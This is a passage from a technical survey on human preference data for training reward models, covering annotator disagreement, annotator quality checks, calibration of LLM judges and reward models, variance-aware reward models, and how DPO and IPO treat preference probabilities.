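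Luck also played some part in the ranking. Jha estimates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, and that ten models spread evenly over the same range would show at least one change with probability 0.86. Jha also resampled the items and found a change in 28% of the resamples. This is lower than the 38% for one pair alone, so the two estimates can't be measuring the same uncertainty. Resampling keeps the annotators who happened to label each item, while the 38% estimate treats the pools' shifts as random draws. Treating the shifts as random and using the actual distances between the models would put the chance of at least one swap well above half.

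It is harder to say how much the pools really differ, because each pool gave only two labels per pair. If there were no ties and 81.5% of experts and 81.5% of crowdworkers preferred the same response on every pair, both pools would be unanimous about half the time, and in 9% of those cases they would pick opposite winners by chance. The shifts in win rates are better evidence of a real difference, because their standard deviation is 1.9 points and sampling error should produce at most about 1.2.

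The 9.2% figure also depends on leaving out the split items. Counting every split pool as a tie lowers it to 2.5%, and the tie-breaking rule that Jha used for the ranking raises it to 29.8%.

Changing the annotator pool could alter a reward model even when the ranking of models stays stable. Experts might prefer cautious medical answers and crowdworkers confident ones, while every model produces some of each. Switching pools would then barely change the ranking, but a reward model would learn to favour caution from the experts and confidence from the crowdworkers. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit such differences, but tested only model judges, which agreed somewhat more often with the crowdworkers.

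### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examines pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators clearly disagreed, and sorts the disagreements into ten causes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
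| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. When another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", the assistant described itself as a database in one response, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited.

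The percentages come from small samples, at most 150 pairs per dataset, so a figure of 20% could easily be off by six points. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Because length is easy to see, they may have attributed some disagreements to it that had another cause. Still, the percentages would have to be very wrong for slips and misclicks to explain most of the disagreements. Even the last row covers flaws in the responses that some annotators missed or thought unimportant.

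### Noise or information

If annotators disagree because of noise around a correct answer, a 65–35 split with 20% wrong labels implies a true split of 75–25, and a majority vote, which records 100–0, is a reasonable way to clean up the data. But if the disagreement reflects real differences in preference, 65–35 is the result the developer wants, and both corrections distort it.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) takes the second view. It cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous language, subjective interpretation and differences in values, and points out that how labels are combined determines which interpretations a model learns about. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety ratings in mental health, found that experts disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. It also cites earlier work in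 which experts often failed to settle the crowd's disagreements and added new ones, a pattern consistent with the 50.1% in MultiPref.

The best evidence for noise is that individual annotators are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that individual annotators gave to pairs of very similar items. The typical annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 for 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and a rating of 0 to a reworded version.

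They also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, and 4 to confusion about the task. The remaining one looked like a genuine view that hadn't yet settled. Because they classified only inconsistent answers, these counts don't show how many annotations in general reflect no real preference.

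As with the divided and wavering populations, separating the two views requires asking the same person the same question repeatedly, since a person may prefer the shorter necklace answer today and the longer one tomorrow. The four labels on a MultiPref item come from four people, so they can't separate the two views, and neither can the table of causes.

Annotators can also disagree consistently over time because they interpret a criterion differently, rather than because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which some annotators take to mean informative, others emotionally supportive and others practical. If the developer had one of these meanings in mind, clearer instructions would be a better remedy than a personalised model.

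### Checking and paying annotators

If carelessness is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have an expert relabel some of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues show why this works badly for preferences. Let $D$ be the population's gap on a pair and $D_e$ the expert's. An annotator who is careful on a share $\eta$ of pairs agrees with the expert with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + \eta\,\overline{D D_e}\big),$$

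where the bar denotes an average over pairs. If both gaps are 0.4 on every pair, a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who tosses a coin on every fifth pair agrees 56.4% of the time. A test that errs 5% of the time in either direction would need about 10,000 relabelled pairs to tell them apart. Even a test that somehow knew the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four real datasets that the team examined.

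One proposal is to give annotators some of the same pairs twice. If a careful annotator ($\eta = 1$) contradicts herself with probability $\delta/2$, an annotator's two labels agree with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1 - \delta)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 95% for the careful annotator and 86% for one with $\eta = 0.8$, and about a hundred repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart.

The method assumes that $\delta$ is small and known. In the test described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, although they were judging answers to their own questions. Either frequent carelessness or frequent honest wavering could explain this, and the formula cannot separate the two because it contains only the product of $\eta$ and $1 - \delta$. The method also does not detect an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either.

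Golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows, can catch an inaccurate annotator. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have a certain answer and look like all the others. Their method picks the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, human labels matched the model's preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than the usual survey check, an inserted instruction such as "Please select the first option". But an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass if the longer response is usually the right one, so someone should check the selected pairs by hand.

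A developer can pay a bonus to annotators who pass a set of checks. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark, so adding checks helps less than one would expect. With $n$ checks, the developer's loss compared with perfect supervision shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if pay rises steadily with the score, and that no other scheme has a faster rate.

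Checks also affect whose preferences the data represent. Coyne contrasts InstructGPT, for which OpenAI used agreement to select annotators, with a 2022 project at Anthropic. The Anthropic researchers deliberately didn't filter workers that way and banned only a few who supplied very poor data. They hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Golden questions are a reasonable compromise if each has only one sensible answer.

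### Corrections for individual annotators

Developers can also keep less reliable annotators and correct for their errors. If annotator $h$ reverses a share $e_h$ of her labels, her gap on every pair is $(1 - 2e_h)D$. Crowd-BT, an older method that Luo and colleagues mention, estimates each annotator's reliability together with the rewards. When preferences are close to even, the most precise estimate weights each label by $1 - 2e_h$, so a label from an annotator with a 5% error rate gets 4.5 times the weight of one from an annotator with a 40% error rate.

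Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. The method leaves the reward model alone and predicts annotator $j$'s score for a response as $\alpha_j r + \beta_j$. The offset $\beta_j$ is higher for generous annotators, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is higher for those who spread their scores widely. Since a few ratings can't determine these numbers well, the method moves each estimate towards the population average:

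$$\alpha_j^{\text{new}} = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1 - \omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau_\alpha^2}{\tau_\alpha^2 + V_j}.$$

Here $\tau_\alpha^2$ is the variance of true slopes across annotators and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. If the two variances are equal and the population average is 1, an estimated slope of 2 shrinks to 1.5. More ratings reduce $V_j$, which gives the annotator's own data more weight.

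For 1,394 people in PRISM, this lowered the typical error in predicting a held-out score by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Fitting each person separately, without the pull towards the average, lowered it by 7.0%. But the method made predictions worse for two of three Llama-family reward models trained to score coherence.

The 8.6% figure overstates the benefit for the preference gap. The offset cancels when one person compares two responses, since $(\alpha_j r + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j r' + \beta_j) = \alpha_j(r - r')$, and in Raj's breakdown most of the improvement comes from offsets. A positive slope can't change which response scores higher, so the share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%. The slope does change the predicted probability. With a reward gap of 1, raising the slope from 1 to 1.5 raises the Bradley–Terry probability from 0.73 to 0.82. The average Bradley–Terry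 loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so the gain came from a minority of annotators.

### Keeping the counts and the names

Disagreement among annotators can be informative, but majority voting discards it and inflates the preference gap, whereas random errors shrink the gap. When 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five labels favours A 68% of the time, and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.37. Using the fraction of annotators who prefer A as a soft label avoids this inflation. Training on a soft label of 0.7 is equivalent to training on ten separate labels of which seven favour A, because its loss is the average of the ten losses.

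*Diverging Preferences* trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, one on majority votes and one on every label. On pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-vote model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79, and the all-label model gave 0.67. On pairs that most annotators had called ties, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. Training on every label lowered both averages, but both models did slightly worse than guessing at separating contested pairs from the rest.

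The team therefore used the distribution of the annotators' verdicts to train a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It picked the preferred response 66% of the time, as often as the ordinary models did. Given one contested and one uncontested pair, it would identify the contested one about 61% of the time.

Soft labels still don't record which annotator gave which label, so they can't distinguish a population whose members disagree with one another from one whose members each waver. Jha recommends keeping every annotator's labels, after finding that two of four datasets couldn't support a comparison of annotator pools. HelpSteer2's release combined the annotators' scores, omitted their identities, and left out the pairs that had caused the most disagreement. PRISM identifies its annotators, which is why Raj could use it, but each conversation has only one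 participant, so no two people judge the same item.

A useful dataset therefore needs annotator identities, some overlap between annotators, and a small number of repeated questions. A developer planning to collect 50,000 labels could show each of 1,000 pairs to its original annotator again some days later, and also to one other person. This requires 2,000 extra labels, and each of the two agreement rates would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. In the two-level model, the difference between the rates is twice the variance in preferences from person to person.

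## Estimating the probability with judges and reward models

Estimating a single preference gap to within ±0.1 can take almost 400 human labels, whereas a judge or a reward model produces a number for any pair in seconds. That number is a good estimate of the preference probability only if it matches how often people would choose each response, and the numbers from untrained judges are often far from it.

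### Four ways to get a probability from a judge

The most direct method is to ask the judge for a number, such as the probability that response B is better than response A. The judge can give the number immediately or write out its reasoning first. A language model's usual training does not tie this number to the share of people who would choose B.

A developer can instead run the same comparison several times and count the verdicts. If A wins seven runs out of ten, the estimate is 0.7. The estimate depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely text. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely text, so the estimate is either 0 or 1.

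The third method needs only one run. Before a judge outputs the letter A or B, it computes a score for each, called a logit. The probability of the letter A, leaving aside every other possible output, is

$$\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B),$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two logits. Their difference is therefore the judge's log-odds, and a difference of 2 gives A a probability of 0.88. If the judge answers without reasoning, the share of repeated verdicts at a temperature of 1 approaches this same number. If it reasons first, the letter mostly repeats a conclusion it has already written down, so the token probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. Only repeated runs can then show whether the reasoning might have gone the other way.

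These three numbers describe the judge rather than the population. A judge that picks A in 95 of 100 runs is consistent, but perhaps only 60% of people prefer A. The fourth method trains the judge to output the share of people who prefer A, as Li and colleagues did in the work on personas described earlier.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs and one person labels each pair. In five of them the judge gives the first response a probability of 0.9, and that response wins four times. In the other five the judge gives it 0.6, and it wins three times.

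The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins. It takes the difference between the average prediction and the share of wins in each bin, and averages these differences with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{average prediction}_k - \text{share of wins}_k\big|.$$

For this judge it is $0.5 \times |0.9 - 0.8| + 0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05$.

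The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. At 0.9, the four wins add 0.01 each and the one loss adds 0.81. At 0.6, the three wins add 0.16 each and the two losses add 0.36 each. The total over the ten comparisons is 2.05, so the score is 0.205.

A second judge that gave 0.7 to all ten pairs would have an ECE of zero, because the first response won seven of the ten. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.21. This judge is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell one pair from another, and only the Brier score penalises that.

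If the true preference probability is $p$ and the judge outputs $q$, the expected Brier score for the pair is

$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The best output is therefore $q = p$. The second term comes from disagreement among people, and no judge can remove it. A perfect judge scores 0.24 on a pair that splits people 60 to 40, but about 0.01 on one that splits them 99 to 1, so Brier scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. A judge that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25 on any dataset without ties, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline.

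Preference datasets list the winner of each pair first, so an ECE calculated directly from them treats the first response as always winning. Suppose a model gives one response in every pair a 0.7 probability of winning, and that response wins 70% of the time. The model's predictions for the listed winners are 0.7 in 70% of pairs and 0.3 in the rest, but every outcome is 1, so the ECE is 0.42. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair in both orders with opposite labels. Predictions of 0.7 then come true 70% of the time and predictions of 0.3 come true 30% of the time, which gives the correct ECE of zero.

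### The order of the responses and the format of the answer

The order in which a judge sees two responses can change its verdict. Jha had three open-weight judges rate 2,500 comparisons from MultiPref in both orders, on the same five-point scale that the human annotators had used. The favoured response changed with the order on 44.6% of items for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 24.5% for Qwen3.6-27B and 23.7% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A judge that chose at random each time and never declared a tie would reverse on 50%. The two Qwen models differ widely despite belonging to the same family, so a developer can't assume that related judges are equally consistent.

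The usual correction is to run both orders and average. Let $p_1$ be the judge's probability for $y$ when $y$ comes first, and $p_2$ its probability for $y$ when $y$ comes second. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat p(y \succ y') = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}.$$

For $y'$, the judge's probabilities are $1 - p_2$ when $y'$ comes first and $1 - p_1$ when it comes second, which average to $1 - \hat p(y \succ y')$. The estimated gap therefore changes sign when the responses swap places, as a preference gap must. For example, if $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, then $y$ gets 0.65 and $y'$ gets 0.35, so the gaps are 0.3 and −0.3. Without the correction, each response would get its first-position probability, 0.8 for $y$ and 0.5 for $y'$, which add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

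Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, describe the same average for any classifier that takes two items as input. They point out that training on both orders encourages the sign flip but doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues trained their judges on every pair in both orders, but the best Gemma-2-9B judge still changed its probability for a response by 0.10 on average when the order changed, about half the 0.19 for the untrained model's token probabilities. Chau and colleagues prefer to build the flip into the model by using $\psi(y, y') - \psi(y', y)$, which changes sign when the responses are swapped, for any function $\psi$ of the ordered pair.

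Averaging the probabilities restores the sign flip, but it may not recover the correct gap size. Suppose the judge would give $y$ a probability of 0.75 if order had no effect, and that being first adds 2 to a response's log-odds while being second subtracts 2. The judge then outputs 0.957 and 0.289, which average to 0.62. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives exactly 0.75. This only works if position has the same size of effect on the log-odds in both orders, which a developer would have to check.

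A judge that always picks the first response averages 0.5, the same as a judge that finds the two responses equal, so the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ is worth recording too. Discarding the pairs on which the verdict reverses would leave only 1,383 of the 2,500 for Jha's least consistent judge. The discarded pairs probably have smaller gaps than the rest, so the average gap among the remaining pairs would be too large.

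The format of the answer can matter more than the order. Jha kept the prompt, temperature and random seed the same and changed only whether the judge answered with a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) or a bare digit. The two versions agreed on 47.2% of 500 items. The judge switched from A to B on 146 items and from B to A on 3. The other 115 disagreements presumably involved a change of grade or a tie.

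Jha traced the effect to the few characters of JSON formatting before the answer, rather than to the method of extracting it. When he supplied that formatting himself and took the most likely next token, the result matched the original JSON answers 94.6% of the time. A shift this one-sided looks like a change in the judge's bias towards a position or a letter. If so, averaging over both orders would cancel part of it, but it would still be wise to use the same format throughout a project and report it.

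### Training a judge to output population shares

Li and colleagues took their pairs from JudgeLM, a collection of instructions with responses from 11 open models. They used 50,000 labels for each of two training methods, one with ten labels per pair and the other with only one.

When each pair had ten labels, the judge was trained with supervised fine-tuning to reproduce a target text that contains the average label as a written number, such as 0.7.

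With one label per pair there is no average to copy, so they used reinforcement learning. The judge outputs a number $q$, and the label $z$ is 1 if B won and 0 if it lost. The reward is $1 - (q - z)^2$, or 0 if the output contains no readable number. If a share $p$ of the population prefers B, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2,$$

which is highest at $q = p$. With a share of 0.7, an output of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while 0.5 earns 0.75 and 1 earns 0.70. The judge can thus learn to output shares from labels that are all 0 or 1. Since it sees each pair's label only once, it has to learn them from what similar pairs have in common.

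They also tried a logarithmic reward, $\log q$ if B won and $\log(1 - q)$ if it lost. Its average is also highest at $q = p$, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. They limited $q$ to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the lowest possible reward was −6.9.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 other pairs with ten labels each. The squared error compares the judge's probability with the average of the ten labels.

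| Method | Mean squared error | Agreement with majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.126 | 78% | 0.118 |
| Stated number after reasoning | 0.107 | 79% | 0.087 |
| Share of 30 verdicts | 0.122 | 79% | 0.137 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 81% | 0.129 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 81% | 0.083 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83% | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85% | 0.114 |
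| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87% | 0.088 |

Temperature scaling divides the difference between the logits by a constant $T$, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled pairs. With $T = 2$, log-odds of 4 become 2, and a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.88. Scaling gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the best training method made over the raw token probabilities, and about two-thirds for the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B. It can't change which response has the higher probability, so agreement with the majority stayed at 81%, while training raised it to 87%.

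Running the judge more times would barely help. Going from 10 runs to 30 reduced the squared error only from 0.125 to 0.122. This small drop suggests the judge's verdicts on a pair were about as consistent, on average, as a 95–5 split. That consistency was the problem, because the judge rarely changed its verdict on pairs that divided the labellers.

Even the best judge had a mean squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points in the probability and 0.55 in the preference gap. Part of this error comes from the targets, because each is a share estimated from only ten labels. That noise can explain at most 0.025 of the mean squared error, so the judge's own typical error is at least 23 percentage points.

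The ECE column is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues computed it against the majority label, not the share. A judge that outputs the true shares therefore looks underconfident. For example, if it output 0.8 for every 80–20 pair, it would agree with the majority every time, and its ECE would be 0.2. This may be why temperature scaling has a slightly lower ECE than the Brier-trained judge even though its squared error is larger.

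Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels while playing personas, so all these numbers measure agreement with Gemini, not with people. An everyday user accounted for 40% of the labels, and the other six personas for 10% each: a technical specialist, a safety advocate, an empathetic communicator, someone who prefers brevity, someone who wants depth, and an arts critic. If the brevity persona had accounted for 40% instead, many of the "true" shares would have been different.

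Li and colleagues also tested their judges on human labels, but did not test how well they predicted the share of people who preferred each response in a given pair. One test measured only whether the judges picked the response that most people preferred. Three people had judged each of its 1,000 comparisons, and the Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Another test used 900 Chatbot Arena prompts, on which people had preferred an early version of Gemma to its successor 43.4% of the time. The most accurate trained judge predicted 36.6%, while one untrained method predicted 74.0%. The trained judge's error of about 7 points is encouraging, but it is an error in an average, so larger errors on individual pairs may have cancelled out.

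### When the sigmoid of a reward gap is a probability

A reward model scores each response without seeing the other, so it has no position bias, and $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$ always gives probabilities that add up to 1. But the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, even a difference in word counts, so the result may not be an accurate estimate of the preference probability.

A score on its own has no probabilistic meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that estimating the probability that a response is correct, for instance to decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model, requires an extra calibration step. Even a well-calibrated preference probability wouldn't give the probability of correctness, since people can prefer a wrong answer.

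The sigmoid of the reward gap estimates the preference probability if the Bradley–Terry assumption roughly holds and the model was trained with the usual logarithmic loss on enough labels from the right population. The estimate is good for pairs similar to those in the training data. A developer can check these conditions together by testing the estimate's calibration on fresh human labels.

That check is needed even when accuracy is high, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but it increases a reward gap of 0.5 to 5 and the corresponding probability from 0.62 to 0.993.

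Training should set the right scale, since the logarithmic loss penalises overconfident predictions. But when each pair has only one label, a wider gap in favour of the recorded winner always fits that label better. Only conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps, and only while the network treats those pairs alike. A large enough network could learn every winner individually and give even the evenly matched poems a wide gap, so stopping training early usually helps. Majority votes worsen the problem by removing conflicting labels before training starts.

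Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on about 8,000 comparisons from MultiPref, using either majority votes or soft labels, with Llama-3.2-3B as the base. The majority votes led to clearly wider reward gaps. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the model trained on majority votes picked the winner 57.1% of the time, but its Brier score was 0.295, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. The soft-label model picked the winner 59.3% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.236.

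On RewardBench, however, the majority-vote model had a better Brier score than the soft-label model, 0.194 against 0.209. Most pairs there have a clear winner, so predicting a wide gap does less harm. Training on soft labels from one dataset also doesn't guarantee calibrated predictions on another. After training on HelpSteer3, even the soft-label model had a Brier score of 0.267 on PPE-P.

Temperature scaling also works for reward models, with $\sigma\big((r(y) - r(y'))/T\big)$ as the probability. If the higher-reward response wins only 80% of fresh comparisons when the reward gap is 4, the gap should have been 1.39, so $T$ should be about 2.9. A single $T$ is enough when reward gaps are too large by the same factor on every kind of prompt. If they are too large for poems but about right for facts, the developer needs to fit a separate $T$ for each kind.

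### How well calibrated reward models are

Recent results vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. *RewardUQ* trained models from the Qwen3 family on UltraFeedback and tested their probabilities on RewardBench. The models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters had an ECE below 0.1 with all four methods compared. The researchers chose the training settings partly for good calibration on UltraFeedback, so a developer who selects settings only for accuracy may get a higher ECE. The smaller model gave many pairs a probability near 0.5, and was slightly overconfident when it strongly favoured one response.

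*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much wider range on the same benchmark. An untuned Qwen-2.5-32B had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6%. The paper's best model, which predicts a probability for each possible grade, had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. These ECEs come from sorting scores into three tiers (bad, normal and good), so they aren't directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*.

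Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where each prompt has one correct response and three others. The standard extension of Bradley–Terry to four responses gives response $i$ a probability of $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ of being the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because one small mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

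Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If a model gives its favourite response a probability of nearly 1 and the other three nearly 0, its ECE, pooled over the four responses, is about half its error rate, or 0.10 for a model that is right 80% of the time. If most of the models are that confident, ranking them by ECE is the same as ranking them by accuracy. A model that gives all four responses 0.25 has an ECE of zero but is useless. The calculation may also be flawed. The formula printed in the paper divides each raw score by the sum of the scores, without the exponentials. If the researchers computed it that way, the results also depend on each model's arbitrary zero point.

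All three studies use benchmarks with reference answers. A model calibrated on them assigns a probability of 0.7 to responses that are the reference answer 70% of the time. This doesn't show that 70% of people would choose those responses. Measuring that takes many human labels on the same pairs.

### Rewards with a spread

With soft labels and temperature scaling, a reward model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the reward gap. A gap near zero may mean that two poems are almost identical, or that half the readers love one of them and half hate it. Variance-aware reward models therefore give each response both an average reward and a standard deviation. If the rewards are normally distributed, Thurstone's formula, given earlier, converts these values into a preference probability.

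Another version keeps the sigmoid and adds normal noise to the reward gap. *RewardUQ* points out that averaging over this noise moves the probability towards 0.5. For an average gap of 2, the probability is 0.88 without noise and about 0.72 when the noise has a standard deviation of 3.

Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine these standard deviations. Multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change any prediction. For example, average rewards of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a preference probability of 0.92, and so do average rewards of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. A developer who only wants the probability can ignore this, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how uncertain an individual response's reward is.

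Their solution adds two labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $a_1$ and a high threshold $a_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from Thurstone's formula. The response's standard deviation $s$ and average reward $r$ are then

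$$s = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = a_1 + s z_1.$$

Let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If a response's reward exceeds −1 with probability 0.84 and exceeds 1 with probability 0.5, the reward has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

The extra labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek judges. Without them, the variance-aware model did about as well as Bradley–Terry. With labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge, the variance-aware model trained on MultiPref had a Brier score of 0.167 on RewardBench, compared with 0.209 for the soft-label Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, it scored 0.239, slightly worse than Bradley–Terry's 0.236. This suggests that some of the gain came from the DeepSeek judge's information about answer quality rather than from better modeling of human disagreement. After training on HelpSteer3, however, the Brier score improved on both benchmarks.

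A normal distribution has a single peak, so it describes the joke badly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) removes this restriction with a method from image generation. A small network starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a possible reward for the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can form two clusters or any other shape. The estimated preference probability is the fraction of comparisons in which a reward drawn for $y$ exceeds one drawn for $y'$.

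Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of the same responses from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the human ratings of helpfulness differed by at least two points. The model's distributions were an average of 0.80 points from the human ratings, compared with 1.03 for a single distribution used for all responses. For correctness, the model also had the smaller average distance, but it did slightly worse on two other measures. The model produced separate clusters for 63% of responses that had both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of those whose human ratings differed by at most one point. Separate clusters are therefore only a weak sign that people disagree about a response.

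The distributions were more useful for finding unreliable comparisons. Wang and colleagues rank pairs by $1 - |2p - 1|$, one minus the absolute preference gap. Setting aside the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. One could also use an ordinary reward model and set aside pairs with small reward gaps, so this improvement doesn't by itself show that the full distribution is needed.

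Counting how often one draw exceeds another can also give the wrong probability, because the draws for the two responses are independent and may correspond to different people, as in Cliff's delta. For the strict and generous annotators in the earlier example, a model that learned both distributions perfectly would output 0.75, although both annotators prefer the second response and the preference probability is 1.

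## Training on the gap or on the log-odds

DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO) can train a language model on the same comparisons, but they treat near-unanimous preferences very differently. For a single pair of responses, DPO shifts the policy in proportion to the log-odds of the preference, while IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative, shifts it in proportion to the preference gap.

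### One pair of responses

Let $h$ measure how much more the trained policy favours $y$ over $y'$ than the reference policy does:

$$h(y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

If training doubles the odds of $y$ against $y'$, then $h$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Both losses also contain $\tau$, which replaces the $\beta$ used in the earlier description of DPO.

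Suppose a share $p$ of the labels favours $y$ and there are no ties. DPO's average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\tau h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\tau h).$$

Its derivative with respect to $h$ is $\tau(\sigma(\tau h) - p)$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\tau h) = p$, which means

$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

IPO uses a squared loss. Each label adds the squared distance between $1/(2\tau)$ and the value of $h$ in the winner's favour, so the average is

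$$p\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(h + \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The derivative is $2h - (2p-1)/\tau$, which is zero at

$$h_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau} = \frac{D}{2\tau}.$$

The table gives the best $h$ for three preference probabilities. The percentage in brackets is how often the policy then chooses $y$ over $y'$ if the reference policy is evenly split between the two.

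| Preference probability | DPO, $\tau = 1$ | IPO, $\tau = 1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 (60%) | 0.10 (52%) | 0.40 (60%) |
| 0.99 | 4.60 (99%) | 0.49 (62%) | 1.96 (88%) |
| 1 | infinite (100%) | 0.50 (62%) | 2.00 (88%) |

The same $\tau$ restrains the policy more under IPO than under DPO. When the preference probability is near 50%, the log-odds are about twice the gap, so DPO's $h$ is about four times IPO's. Dividing IPO's $\tau$ by four removes that difference, as the last column shows, and the two losses then differ only for strong preferences. Raising the probability from 99% to 100% barely changes IPO's target but makes DPO's infinite.

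### Win rates against the sampling distribution

Azar and colleagues derive both methods from one general objective, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the sampling distribution, from which the compared responses come, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the policy's average reward minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO uses $\Psi(p) = p$, so the first term is the policy's win rate against $\mu$, which stays fixed, unlike the opponent in the game-based training described earlier.

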